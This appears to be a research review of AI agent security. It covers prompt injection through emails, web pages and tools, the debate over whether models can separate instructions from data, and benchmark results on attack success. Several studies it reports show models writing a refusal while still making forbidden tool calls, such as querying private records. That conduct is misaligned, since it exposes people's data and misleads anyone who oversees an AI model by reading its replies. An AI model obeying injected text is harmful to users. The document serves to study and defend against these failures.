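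Monitoring agents may not help if different companies run them. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes agents that each compute a harmless piece of a dangerous program and pass the results to another agent, which combines them. Each monitor checks only its own agent's requests. A monitor with access to everything could check the whole program, but the companies would have to agree to install it.

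Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, examined 12,230 publicly available tools on 1,360 MCP servers. They confirmed that 487 could take in outside text, 406 could read private data and 190 could send data out. Of the 1,062 tools with at least one of these abilities, 1,043 had only one and just two had all three. Checking each tool separately for the complete trifecta would therefore have flagged only two tools, yet a user who installs one tool of each kind has a complete attack path.

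### A possible path is not a likely one

Zhao and colleagues also tested ten such paths in Cursor, a programming tool, which they set to run tools without asking the user. They tried each path ten times. The data got out in 36 of the 100 attempts, and individual paths worked between zero and eight times. The path that never worked combined a web scraper, a work planner and a record-collection service, and the researchers think the model was unlikely to use such unrelated tools together.

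Zhao and colleagues then tested different models on the same path, in which the tools fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email. Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked the file in 53 of 75 attempts, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked it in none. Since the path was the same, the difference came from how each model responded to the injected text. Willison's statement that an attacker can "easily" trick an agent with all three ingredients was therefore too strong for some models even in 2025, at least against the three attack wordings tested.

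### Can a model learn the difference?

How much the count matters in the long run depends on whether developers can make models reliably separate instructions from data. The usual comparison is with SQL injection. A careless website pastes whatever a visitor types into a command in SQL, a database query language, so a visitor can type SQL and get the database to run it. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which fix the structure of the command before the visitor's text goes in, so the database cannot treat the text as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that better recognition of hostile queries did not solve the problem.

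Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection because he thought both came from mixing trusted and untrusted text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning against the comparison by David C in December 2025. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that a database handles commands and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that difference. A language model only predicts the next token, a word or part of one, from the text so far. Training it to prioritise instructions, or marking some text as data, adds a distinction the underlying technology lacks. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

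David C's conclusion is a forecast based on how models work. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove something similar. They consider an observer who sees one of a model's internal states and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If the two are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

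P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if both kinds of text produce the same distribution of states and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. With TV at 0.98, the best guesser is wrong 1% of the time. Any overlap leaves some error.

The overlap is certain at the model's input, because the word "send" has the same numerical representation whoever wrote it. But a model chooses its actions using later states, which also reflect the surrounding words and any markers showing who wrote what. Pant and colleagues assume without proof that the overlap also exists in those states. The two sides disagree about how small training can make the overlap there.

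The proof also concerns a narrow property, that rewording or re-encoding a text without changing its meaning should not change what the model authorises. A model could have this property and still obey a plainly worded email from a stranger. Pant and colleagues accept that some defences work better than others in practice, and they exclude systems in which a separate program authorises the tool calls. Their argument is a good reason to distrust any promise that the model alone can prevent every attack, but it includes no estimate of how often attacks will succeed.

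One argument for training is that models learn many distinctions nobody built into them. Developers train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks the system's instructions above the user's and the user's above anything a tool returns. In 2024, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* reported that neither prompting nor fine-tuning could make models reliably separate instructions from data and remain useful. In 2026, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *IH-Challenge* that training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%, with little loss of ability. The trained model also reached the ceiling of an internal test of injection attacks on agents. However, that test used a fixed set of attacks, and *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, consistently got past the defences of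 GPT-5.5, a larger model.

A possible compromise is to change the model's design. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the numerical representation of every word marked as data, so "send" in an email enters the model with a different representation from "send" in an instruction. Later stages of the model still process the two together, and the harness has to mark the right text as data.

### What would settle it

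*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why a model might resist an injection. The model may recognise that the text came from a web page, or it may match the text to attacks it met in training. Only the first would protect it against a new kind of attack. The paper's measurements suggest that current defences work in the second way, because the models' internal states reflected how a text sounded more than the label marking its source. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data from agents, the success rate rose from 2% where confusion about the text's source was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

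Researchers could test fairly directly whether a model has learned the division by giving it the same sentence once as the user's request and once inside an email, and then varying the email's wording. If it has, moving the sentence should change what the model does, but rewording the email should not. The attacks would have to be adaptive and unlike those in the training data. The model would also need to run real tools. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that an earlier test, IHEval, supplied the tool calls and their results ready-made.

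The test also has to measure usefulness, because a model that ignored all its email would otherwise pass. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) sets a suitable standard, in which the model can use untrusted text for information but the text cannot change its goals, permissions or rules for using tools. If success rates for new attacks kept falling under these conditions, the case for training would be much stronger, but David C's forecast would look right if each round of training stopped only the attacks it had covered.

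No such experiment can show that the success rate is zero. Even if the 75 failed attempts on GPT-5 had been independent, they would be compatible with a true success rate of almost 4% per attempt. Whether a risk of that size is acceptable depends on the assistant's permissions. It may be tolerable for an assistant that sorts invoices into folders, but probably not for one that can pay them.

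## Experiments comparing the same model with and without tools

An assistant can also misuse its permissions because its own user asks it to. Someone at the accountant's firm might ask it to retrieve a client's file that he has no right to see. Developers train models to refuse such requests and test whether they do, but much of this work has dealt with written replies. If a model trained to refuse in chat also refuses when it can call tools, the developer's chat tests are a fair guide to what the assistant will do with the firm's files.

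System cards can't establish whether tools make a model more likely to carry out harmful requests, because their chat tests and agent tests use different requests. Researchers get closer with a *matched design*, in which they give the same model the same request in plain chat and again with tools, then count how often a request it refused in chat leads to a harmful action. Ideally only the tools would differ, but this is hard to arrange because "write a threatening email" has to become "send this person a threatening email" before an agent can act on it. The harmful request comes from the user in all these experiments, so they provide little evidence about how models handle instructions that a stranger plants in an email.

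### Browser agents in 2024

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) reports an early comparison of this kind. It uses BrowserART, a set of 100 harmful tasks, each written in a chat version and a browser version. The browser version keeps the meaning and adds what an agent needs to act. For example, a chat request for a plan becomes a request to email or post the plan. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tasks could not affect real people.

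GPT-4o attempted 12 of the 100 tasks in chat and 74 as a browser agent. GPT-4 Turbo's count rose from 8 to 67. The increase was much smaller for Claude 3 Opus (2 to 11) and Llama 3.1 (2 to 10), so the gap depended heavily on the model.

Browser agents read long pages, and length alone might have made the models refuse less often. Kumar and colleagues tested this by pasting the code of a Wikipedia page, almost 25,000 tokens long, before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 attempted more tasks, going from 5 to 8. This rules out length as the main cause for the other models. However, unlike the chat models, the agents also had a record of their earlier actions, a reworded task and different standing instructions, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences. GPT-4o judged which attempts were harmful. It wrongly labelled some harmful and others harmless, but the researchers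 thought these mistakes were too few to change the result.

In the logs, some agents wrote "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request", sometimes several times, and then clicked the button anyway.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, made that oddity their main measurement. In February 2026 they tested six models that were then at or near the frontier: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5. Each worked in six settings (pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure) with four or five mock tools that returned invented private data. The user made seven kinds of improper request in each setting, most of them with a jailbreak. The tests produced 17,420 usable runs, including variations and legitimate requests used as a control.

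Software scored the words and the actions separately. A run counts as a GAP case if the model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused in its final text and disclosed none of the planted private data there. The benchmark measures whether a model's words match its actions within one session. It is not quite a comparison of chat with tool use, because the models had tools in every run, although later work, including the October study described below, treats it as one.

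Models often refused in their final text after attempting a forbidden tool call. When the standing instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in its final text 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79.3%) it had attempted a forbidden call. The share was 7.2% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models.

A model writes its final text after the tool calls, so in these cases it may query the patient records, receive them and only then decline to pass them on. The user has not received the data, but a hospital would still count the query as a breach, and the refusal can mislead anyone who monitors the agent by reading its replies. Under neutral instructions, all six models fetched private data and put it in the reply more often than they produced GAP cases. GPT-5.2 did this in 46% of improper requests, while 21% were GAP cases.

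Changing the standing instructions made a large difference. The safety version told the model to check that each action was authorised before calling a tool, and to explain its refusal if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. The table shows how often the models got through an improper request without attempting a forbidden call:

| Model | Neutral instructions | With safety reminder | With encouragement to use tools |
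|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The reminder helped every model and more than doubled GPT-5.2's share of safe runs. But 219 GAP cases remained, about 5% of the roughly 4,500 improper requests made with the reminder. Almost half of these cases were in the legal setting, where talk of privilege and confidentiality seems to prompt a written refusal without stopping the search. DeepSeek, anomalously, improved when told to use tools. It made fewer tool calls of every kind under that instruction, and nobody has explained why.

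Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes from avoiding tools, not from better judgement about which calls to make. Under neutral instructions, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls between 11% and 24% of the time. The conclusion may be too harsh, since making no call is usually the right response to an improper request, and counting only runs with calls excludes those successes.

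The scoring rules are strict. The tool descriptions include a warning that the tools access sensitive data, so in four of the six settings any call to a data tool counts as forbidden, including one a model might make to understand the situation. The rules also recorded violations on 3.8% of legitimate requests. For DeepSeek the rate was 14.2%, enough to make its results look noticeably worse than they were.

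A keyword search of the failed runs suggests that in 222 of its 254 failures, Claude noted a risk in its written reasoning but went ahead anyway. In one run, it identified a jailbreak and resolved not to play along, then tried to read four passwords and keys because it reasoned that the tools had their own access controls. The software did block the calls in that run, but nothing would have stopped them in the runs without a block. The keyword categories are rough, and the researchers did not check them against human readers.

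### The same request in chat and with tools

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, October 2026) presents the same requests with and without tools. It uses 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request has a chat version without tools, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure, such as a claim to have special authority. The harmful prompts therefore consist of 384 requests in three versions each.

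The experiment tested five open models, whose weights anyone can download. Each of the twenty tools had one rule for identifying unsafe calls. A rule might flag a call that asks for protected health information, for example, or one that leaves the approval field empty. The models produced the calls, but the calls were not executed.

Their main measure is *conditioned divergence*:

Δ = (requests refused in chat whose tool version led to an unsafe call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

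The score is calculated only over the requests a model refused in chat, so a model can't get a high score just by refusing very few. Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. When the same requests came with tools, about 150 of those 289 (51.9%) led to an unsafe call.

The published rates also allow the opposite calculation. Qwen made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209. Subtracting the 150 leaves 59 unsafe calls among the 95 requests it had *not* refused in chat, a rate of 62%. The last column of this table applies the same subtraction to each model:

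| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call where it had refused in chat | Unsafe call where it had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 13.2% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% | 14% |

In every model, a chat refusal was therefore associated with a lower risk of an unsafe call. The risk was halved for Llama but only slightly lower for Qwen. Chat refusal rates would have been even less useful for comparing models, because Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often but Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. Command R looks safest mainly because it seldom used tools. It made a call on only 11% of harmful requests, every one of them unsafe, and on 40% of harmless requests.

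Most of the gap was present without any jailbreak. Adding jailbreak pressure raised Qwen's divergence to 65.7% and Mistral's to 34.7%, but it made no difference to Llama or Command R and slightly lowered Gemma's.

It is less clear that the tools themselves caused the gap. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the tool prompts name the tool to use, so the wording changed along with the access. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects. Cartagena and Teixeira worded each request in two ways, one naming the target and the other describing only the goal. The wording made a significant difference only for GPT-5.2, about 10 percentage points. This makes it less likely that naming a tool explains the whole gap, although they tested different models from Gupta and colleagues.

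In the chat condition, a model asked to pull a patient record may decline simply because it has no access to patient records. The study counts any response that declines as a refusal, so some of Qwen's 289 refusals may have been statements of inability, which would disappear once it had a tool.

In one transcript, a user asked Gemma to "quietly pull" a patient's record without an access request. Gemma replied that it could not, citing privacy and ethics, and asked for the patient's number. But the same output contained a call for the full record of patient 12345, a number the user had never given. The call was simulated; a real hospital database might have returned nothing, or another patient's file. Under the rules, the call is a violation either way, which is reasonable as a measure of what the model tried to do but doesn't measure harm.

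Safety reminders helped here too, but the effect varied by model. They cut divergence from 25% to 3% in Gemma, from 37% to 11% in Llama and from 63% to 39% in Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% in Mistral. Instructions that encouraged tool use, which a software company might well write to make its product more helpful, roughly doubled the rate in Mistral and Command R and did not raise it in the other three models. A company that builds its own harness can therefore gain a lot from a few sentences of instructions, as OpenAI's confirmation policy also suggested, but it has to test them on the model it is using.

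### What happens to the refusal inside the model

Cartagena and Teixeira propose that a model can refuse in text but comply through tool calls because writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, and safety training has mostly shaped the first. They saw only what the models produced, so their data cannot test this explanation.

Gupta and colleagues examined the models' internal representations. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. Earlier research had found that in chat models one direction in the space of these vectors is closely tied to refusing. Gupta and colleagues estimated that direction for each model by subtracting the average vector on harmless prompts from the average vector on harmful ones. They could then measure how strongly any prompt activates this direction just before the model starts to respond.

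The signal was weaker with tools than without in every model except Llama. In all five models, a weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call and a run without one were picked at random, the signal was lower in the unsafe run 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

To test whether the weakened signal caused the unsafe calls or only predicted them, the researchers restored it to its level in chat and reran the unsafe cases. This stopped 24% of the unsafe calls in Qwen, 20% in Mistral, 13% in Llama and 34% in Command R, so the weakened signal does not fully explain the unsafe calls in those models. In Gemma it stopped 90%, but from a small starting number. Most of the runs that became safe did so because the model no longer called any tool, and at least 80% of the remaining calls were unsafe. The signal seems to influence whether a model acts much more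 than which action it picks.

Even this partial explanation calls for caution. Removing a refusal signal should make a model refuse less. Removing the signal the researchers isolated had that effect in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more (from 78% to 94% in Qwen), so the signal in those two models is not simply refusal. Llama's rate of unsafe calls before any intervention is also inconsistent, at 29% in the main comparison and 61% in the restoration experiment, and the paper does not explain the difference.

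Manually strengthening the signal is a limited remedy. At the strongest setting that left Qwen's output coherent, unsafe calls fell from 54% to 24%, but harmless tool use also fell, from 66% to 48%. In Mistral, a gentler setting reduced unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless use. No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls while keeping the agent useful.

### When the tools are harmless

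In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (October 2026) tested tools that, unlike those in the experiments above, could not do damage themselves, so any harm lay in the model's written answer. They gave models a picture and a harmful question about it, such as how to do what the pickpocket in the photo is doing. The models either answered directly or could first zoom in, label objects, read text in the image or run code on it.

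All eleven models more often failed to refuse when they had the tools. The average increase was 5.7 percentage points, ranging from 2.3 for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo. Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most reliably without tools, failed to refuse 13.6% of requests without them and 18.1% with them. The increase is modest compared with Qwen's 52%, but the comparison is cleaner because the request and the picture stayed the same. The comparison also includes larger and newer models, up to Claude Opus 4.7 from April 2026.

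Apart from the tools, only the standing instructions differed, since the agents needed to know how to use their tools. To test whether this mattered, Takehi and colleagues ran five commercial models with both short and elaborate instructions. Tools added 3.8 points with the short version and 4.2 with the elaborate one, while changing the instructions alone changed the result by at most half a point. They also replaced the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture. Failures stayed at about 34%, so the zoomed images were apparently not misleading the models.

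The researchers' preferred explanation is that the harmful question gets buried under tool results. Among requests that a model had refused without tools, failures were close to zero when it made no tool calls and rose with each further call. This is weak evidence, because a model that is going to answer probably makes more calls to examine the picture than one that is going to refuse. A second experiment is better evidence. Repeating the original question and picture just before the final answer reduced failures by 7.6% on average, and failures fell in every model.

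The researchers report Google's own image-examining version of Gemini 3 Flash separately because they could not control its tools. It failed to refuse 48.2% of requests, compared with 33.1% for the ordinary version. This 15.1-point gap is larger than any in the main experiment, and it was measured in a product feature rather than a laboratory harness. However, Google may have changed more than the tools between the two versions.

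### Reading a web page

The page a browsing agent has just read can also affect whether it refuses a request. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, May 2026) studied this effect using ordinary pages that nobody had tampered with. According to the paper, Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that giving agents access to retrieval lowers their refusal rates even without an attacker, and An and colleagues found the same year that harmless documents can weaken a model's safeguards. Those agents chose their own searches and sources, so it was hard to tell what had made them less safe.

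Nawal and colleagues therefore fixed the page. They matched 320 harmful requests with 1,405 real web pages and tested eight open models of between 3 and 32 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance):

| What the model received | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| The harmful request alone | 1.80 |
| The request with a relevant page pasted in | 2.47 |
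| A relevant page, fetched for an innocent request just before the harmful one | 2.44 |
| The harmful request, with an instruction to fetch a relevant page | 2.66 |
| The harmful request, with an instruction to fetch an irrelevant page | 1.72 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% with the request alone to 47.1% when the model fetched a relevant page. Over three-quarters of the rise in the average score also appeared when the researchers pasted the page in, so most of the effect comes from the text rather than from using a tool. The rest seems to depend on timing, as a model that has already fetched a page in response to a harmful request is slightly less likely to then refuse. Nawal and colleagues call this *commitment bias*.

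When the pages were irrelevant, the instruction to fetch a page was the same but the harm disappeared, which suggests that the wording alone did not cause it. This check is imperfect because the prompt told the model to base its answer on the page, and an irrelevant page contains little it could use.

Pages that argue against the harmful behaviour, with warnings and disclaimers, still raised the average score from 1.80 to 2.25. One model refused to write a bomb threat but wrote a detailed one after reading a page about evacuating a building, though the page contained no such threat. Nawal and colleagues suggest that a page on the subject brings out what the model already knows about it. Their evidence is that refusals returned when they masked the subject's keywords but kept the page's disapproving tone. The filter they tested for dangerous pages missed most of them, flagging 18.8% of the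 disapproving pages and 39.4% of those that openly helped.

These numbers are for small open models. Compared with no page, disapproving pages raised the score in all six commercial models tested, but by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. The scores of two Gemini models rose by 0.39 and 0.61. Pages with different attitudes also differ in length, source and vocabulary, so tone may not explain all the differences in score.

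### Deciding whether to open the page

*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), by the same team, examines the earlier decision of whether to fetch a page. The team gave seven open models a web address with either a harmful request or a request to summarise the page. The models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of the summary requests. For the harmful requests, the rate ranged from 7.8% in Mistral-7B to 89.9% in Mistral Nemo. Three commercial models fetched it for 21% to 44% of harmful requests. Most models therefore held back to some extent before acting, which would not be expected if refusing and acting were strictly separate.

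Models could still give harmful answers without using their tools. Mistral-7B hardly ever fetched the page, but it usually answered the harmful request from memory. Counting only harmful answers that followed a tool call would have given it a rate of 7.8%, the lowest of the seven models, when its true rate was 67.2%. A test of an agent also has to score the answers it gives without using its tools.

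In 33.6% of the harmful fetches, the model also wrote a refusal in the same turn. This repeats the GAP result with plain requests and no jailbreaks. The act was milder, though, because fetching a public page changes nothing and may be appropriate, for example if the agent needs to see what it is refusing. Adding a safety warning to the instructions, the tool description or both cut harmful fetches by about 14 percentage points on average. With both warnings, models still fetched the page for 6% to 72% of harmful requests.

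Nawal and colleagues also tried to identify which words in a request most affect the fetching rate. Neutralising the action ("explain how to produce") changed the rate by 19 points, and neutralising the topic changed it by 8. This suggests that the models respond more to what the user wants done than to a forbidden subject, although rewriting the action also changes the meaning of the request and sometimes makes it read unnaturally.

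### Training for tools and training to refuse

Developers often train a model further to make it better at using tools, and this could erode refusals that it learned earlier, but there is little direct evidence. Nawal and colleagues cite several works showing that further training can weaken safety, both in written answers and in agents, including a 2025 paper by Hahm and colleagues on training for agent tasks. Takehi and colleagues tested eleven models, including AdaReasoner, which its makers had tuned specifically for tool use. It had the highest rate of failing to refuse harmful requests, at 66.3% without tools and 71.2% with them. However, it was also the smallest model they tested, and they did not compare it with the same model before the tuning, so the tuning may not be the cause.

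The evidence is better on the reverse question of whether teaching a model to refuse in writing also restrains its tool calls. Nawal and colleagues trained their seven models on 80 harmful requests with written refusals and 80 harmless requests with helpful answers. None of the examples contained a tool call. After this training, the rate of harmful fetches fell by 61.5 percentage points in Mistral Nemo, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 19.6 in Llama-3.1-8B, and all three still fetched the page for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. In these models, at least, the written refusal and the decision to act must have something in common.

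Training damaged the other four models. Llama-3.2-3B fetched fewer pages for harmless requests as well, Qwen2.5-7B got stuck repeating fragments of tool calls, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped using the tool for harmless requests altogether. The researchers trained each model only once, with a single recipe, so a different recipe might have avoided some of this damage, and a repeat run might have produced worse results for the three models that did well.

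## Measured resistance to injected instructions

In those experiments, the harmful request came from the user. Testers measure how often a third party's attack succeeds by giving an agent an ordinary task and planting the attack in material the agent needs to complete it.

### How a test works

Several later tests build on *AgentDojo* (2024), by researchers at ETH Zurich. It simulates four settings: a bank, a travel-booking service, a team chat on Slack, and an office with email, a calendar and file storage. Each test case pairs a legitimate *user task*, such as summarising the unread emails and forwarding the summary to a team leader, with an *injection task* that the attacker wants done, such as sending the user's calendar to an outside server. The attack text appears where a stranger's words naturally would, for example in the body of an email.

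The agent then works on the user task with its simulated tools. When it stops, a program checks the mailbox or bank account to see whether the email was sent or the money transferred, so the result doesn't depend on another language model's judgement.

The testers score the agent on usefulness, the share of user tasks it completes, and on attack success, the share of test cases in which it carries out the injection task. They also give the agent each injection task as if the user had asked for it, to check whether it can do the task at all. Otherwise, an agent that can't export a calendar would look secure against an injection telling it to export one.

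*AgentDojo* began with 97 user tasks and 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations. *AgentDojo* describes its attacks as relatively simple, and its agents handled only text. A good score on the standard attacks therefore shows only that an agent withstands relatively simple, publicly available ones.

### Attacks written for one model

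Standard attacks can understate how vulnerable a model is. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of office tasks and tested them on other office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases.

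The new attacks, written for the office, also worked in the bank, the travel service and the team chat. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the accountant's set-up.

CAISI also added injection tasks that could do more damage, and looked closely at five of varying severity. In the mildest, the agent sends an innocuous email to a stranger. In the worst, it emails out the user's five largest files, deletes the originals and sends the user a ransom demand. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by task. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which could enable many further attacks. Attempts to steal large amounts of data succeeded less often, but a firm that holds tax returns would worry more about them than about a stray email.

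### Repeated attempts

A language model's output varies from run to run, so an attack that fails once may work on another try. When CAISI tried each of the five tasks 25 times, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

If every attempt has the same chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This formula gives the earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts with a 1% chance of success each. At that rate, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 69 attempts and a 95% chance after 299. A 1% rate is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured this rate against an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques, and describes it as a meaningful risk.

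Measured results, however, fall below what the formula predicts. The table compares the two. Its figures come from CAISI and, for newer Claude models, from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and an extract from Anthropic's Opus 5 system card reproduced in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026). The Gray Swan tests come from the security company that also tested Astra.

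| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CAISI's five tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
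| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The formula for independent attempts is roughly accurate for a few attempts but greatly overestimates the success rate over many. If each attempt had independently succeeded 17.8% of the time, the cumulative success rate would have reached 78.6% by the eighth attempt, but attacks on Opus 4.6 took 200 attempts to reach that rate.

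One likely reason is that some targets are much weaker than others. Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time against ten mailboxes in a hundred and never against the other ninety. The average success rate is 1% per attempt. After 100 attempts on every mailbox, the attacker has broken into about 10% of them, rather than the 63% we would expect if every mailbox had the same 1% risk per attempt. A user who doesn't know which kind of mailbox she has can't take much reassurance from the lower figure.

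The attempts also affect each other. An adaptive attacker improves with practice, while a run of strange invoices may alert somebody at the firm. If many firms use the same assistant, an email that works at one will probably work at others, so the break-ins may happen around the same time.

### What developers report

Developers test under such different conditions that a success rate means little on its own. The table gives several recent results. The Claude figures come from VentureBeat, which took them from Anthropic's system cards, and the Astra figure comes from OpenAI. "Safeguards" are protections the developer runs around the model, such as filters.

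| Model | What the agent operated | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A computer, through its screen | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A computer, through its screen | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A computer, through its screen | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | Web browser | Rate per attempt | Off | 31.5% |
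| Claude Opus 4.8 | Web browser | Rate per attempt | On | 0.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Coding, other tools and a computer | 15 | On | 8.5% |

An agent's resistance to injected instructions depends heavily on what it operates. Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in the coding environment, but when it worked through a screen, more than one in six first attempts succeeded. A company building a screen-operating assistant therefore can't rely on the coding result.

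Safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.8's browser agent to about a sixtieth of its level without them. They helped Opus 4.6 much less after 200 attempts. Anthropic may have improved its safeguards between February and May, or safeguards may be less effective against repeated attempts. The two tests can't distinguish these explanations, because the models and tools also differed.

Even without safeguards, the browser results have improved. VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview, which was not on sale at the time. No attacks then succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That headline goes too far, because even if the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers might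 try, no successes in 129 is still compatible with a true rate of about 2%. The result also applies to Anthropic's own software, whereas the accountant's supplier wrote its own harness.

Anthropic and OpenAI have published results from Gray Swan's benchmark, which replays attacks that people devised in public contests. The score is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the kinds of harm tested. In Anthropic's comparison, Opus 5 scored 2.0%, Meta's Muse Spark 16.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0%. In OpenAI's comparison, which used 1,810 attacks from contests held in early 2026, Astra scored 8.5% and Sol 27.0%.

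Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable, because Sol's scores on both tests show that the tests were not equally hard. With Sol as a rough common reference, Opus 5 scored a tenth as high as Sol on one test, and Astra scored a little under a third as high on the other. This suggests that Opus 5 is more resistant than Astra, though the ratios might change if both faced the same attacks.

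Opus 4.8's measured resistance varied greatly with the test. Contest attacks succeeded on 0.5% of first attempts, but attacks in Anthropic's browser test succeeded on 31.5% of attempts when the model had no safeguards. The contest attacks are strong, but they were written before the test and could not be revised for the model being tested. Developers don't always run both kinds of test. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, the links between the model and outside services.

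### Contests and outside testers

In live contests, attackers can adapt their methods as they go. Gray Swan ran one against 13 leading models working as coding agents, computer-use agents or agents with other tools. The company reports 464 participants and more than 272,000 attacks (Dziemian, 2026). Attackers had to hijack the agent without the user noticing, which is harder than just hijacking it and closer to what a real attacker would want. They succeeded against every model at least once.

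A single success in tens of thousands of attempts would be a weak result, and the models differed sharply in how often attacks succeeded. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, which draws on the same contest, found that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on more resistant models tended to work on less resistant ones too, but not the other way round. Some attacks worked across many models and situations. A test made of attacks that beat less resistant models will therefore overstate a more resistant model's security, and a company that uses a less resistant model has to expect attacks first developed against a more resistant one.

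In late 2026 Gray Swan began publishing its own results for models from many developers. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Anthropic's models were close behind. Against Nvidia's open model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 17% of the time. They probably aren't independent, so the first attempt may well succeed more often than that.

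Open models generally resisted injected instructions less well than closed ones. Anyone can run an open model on their own computers without the developer's external safeguards, so the model's own resistance matters more.

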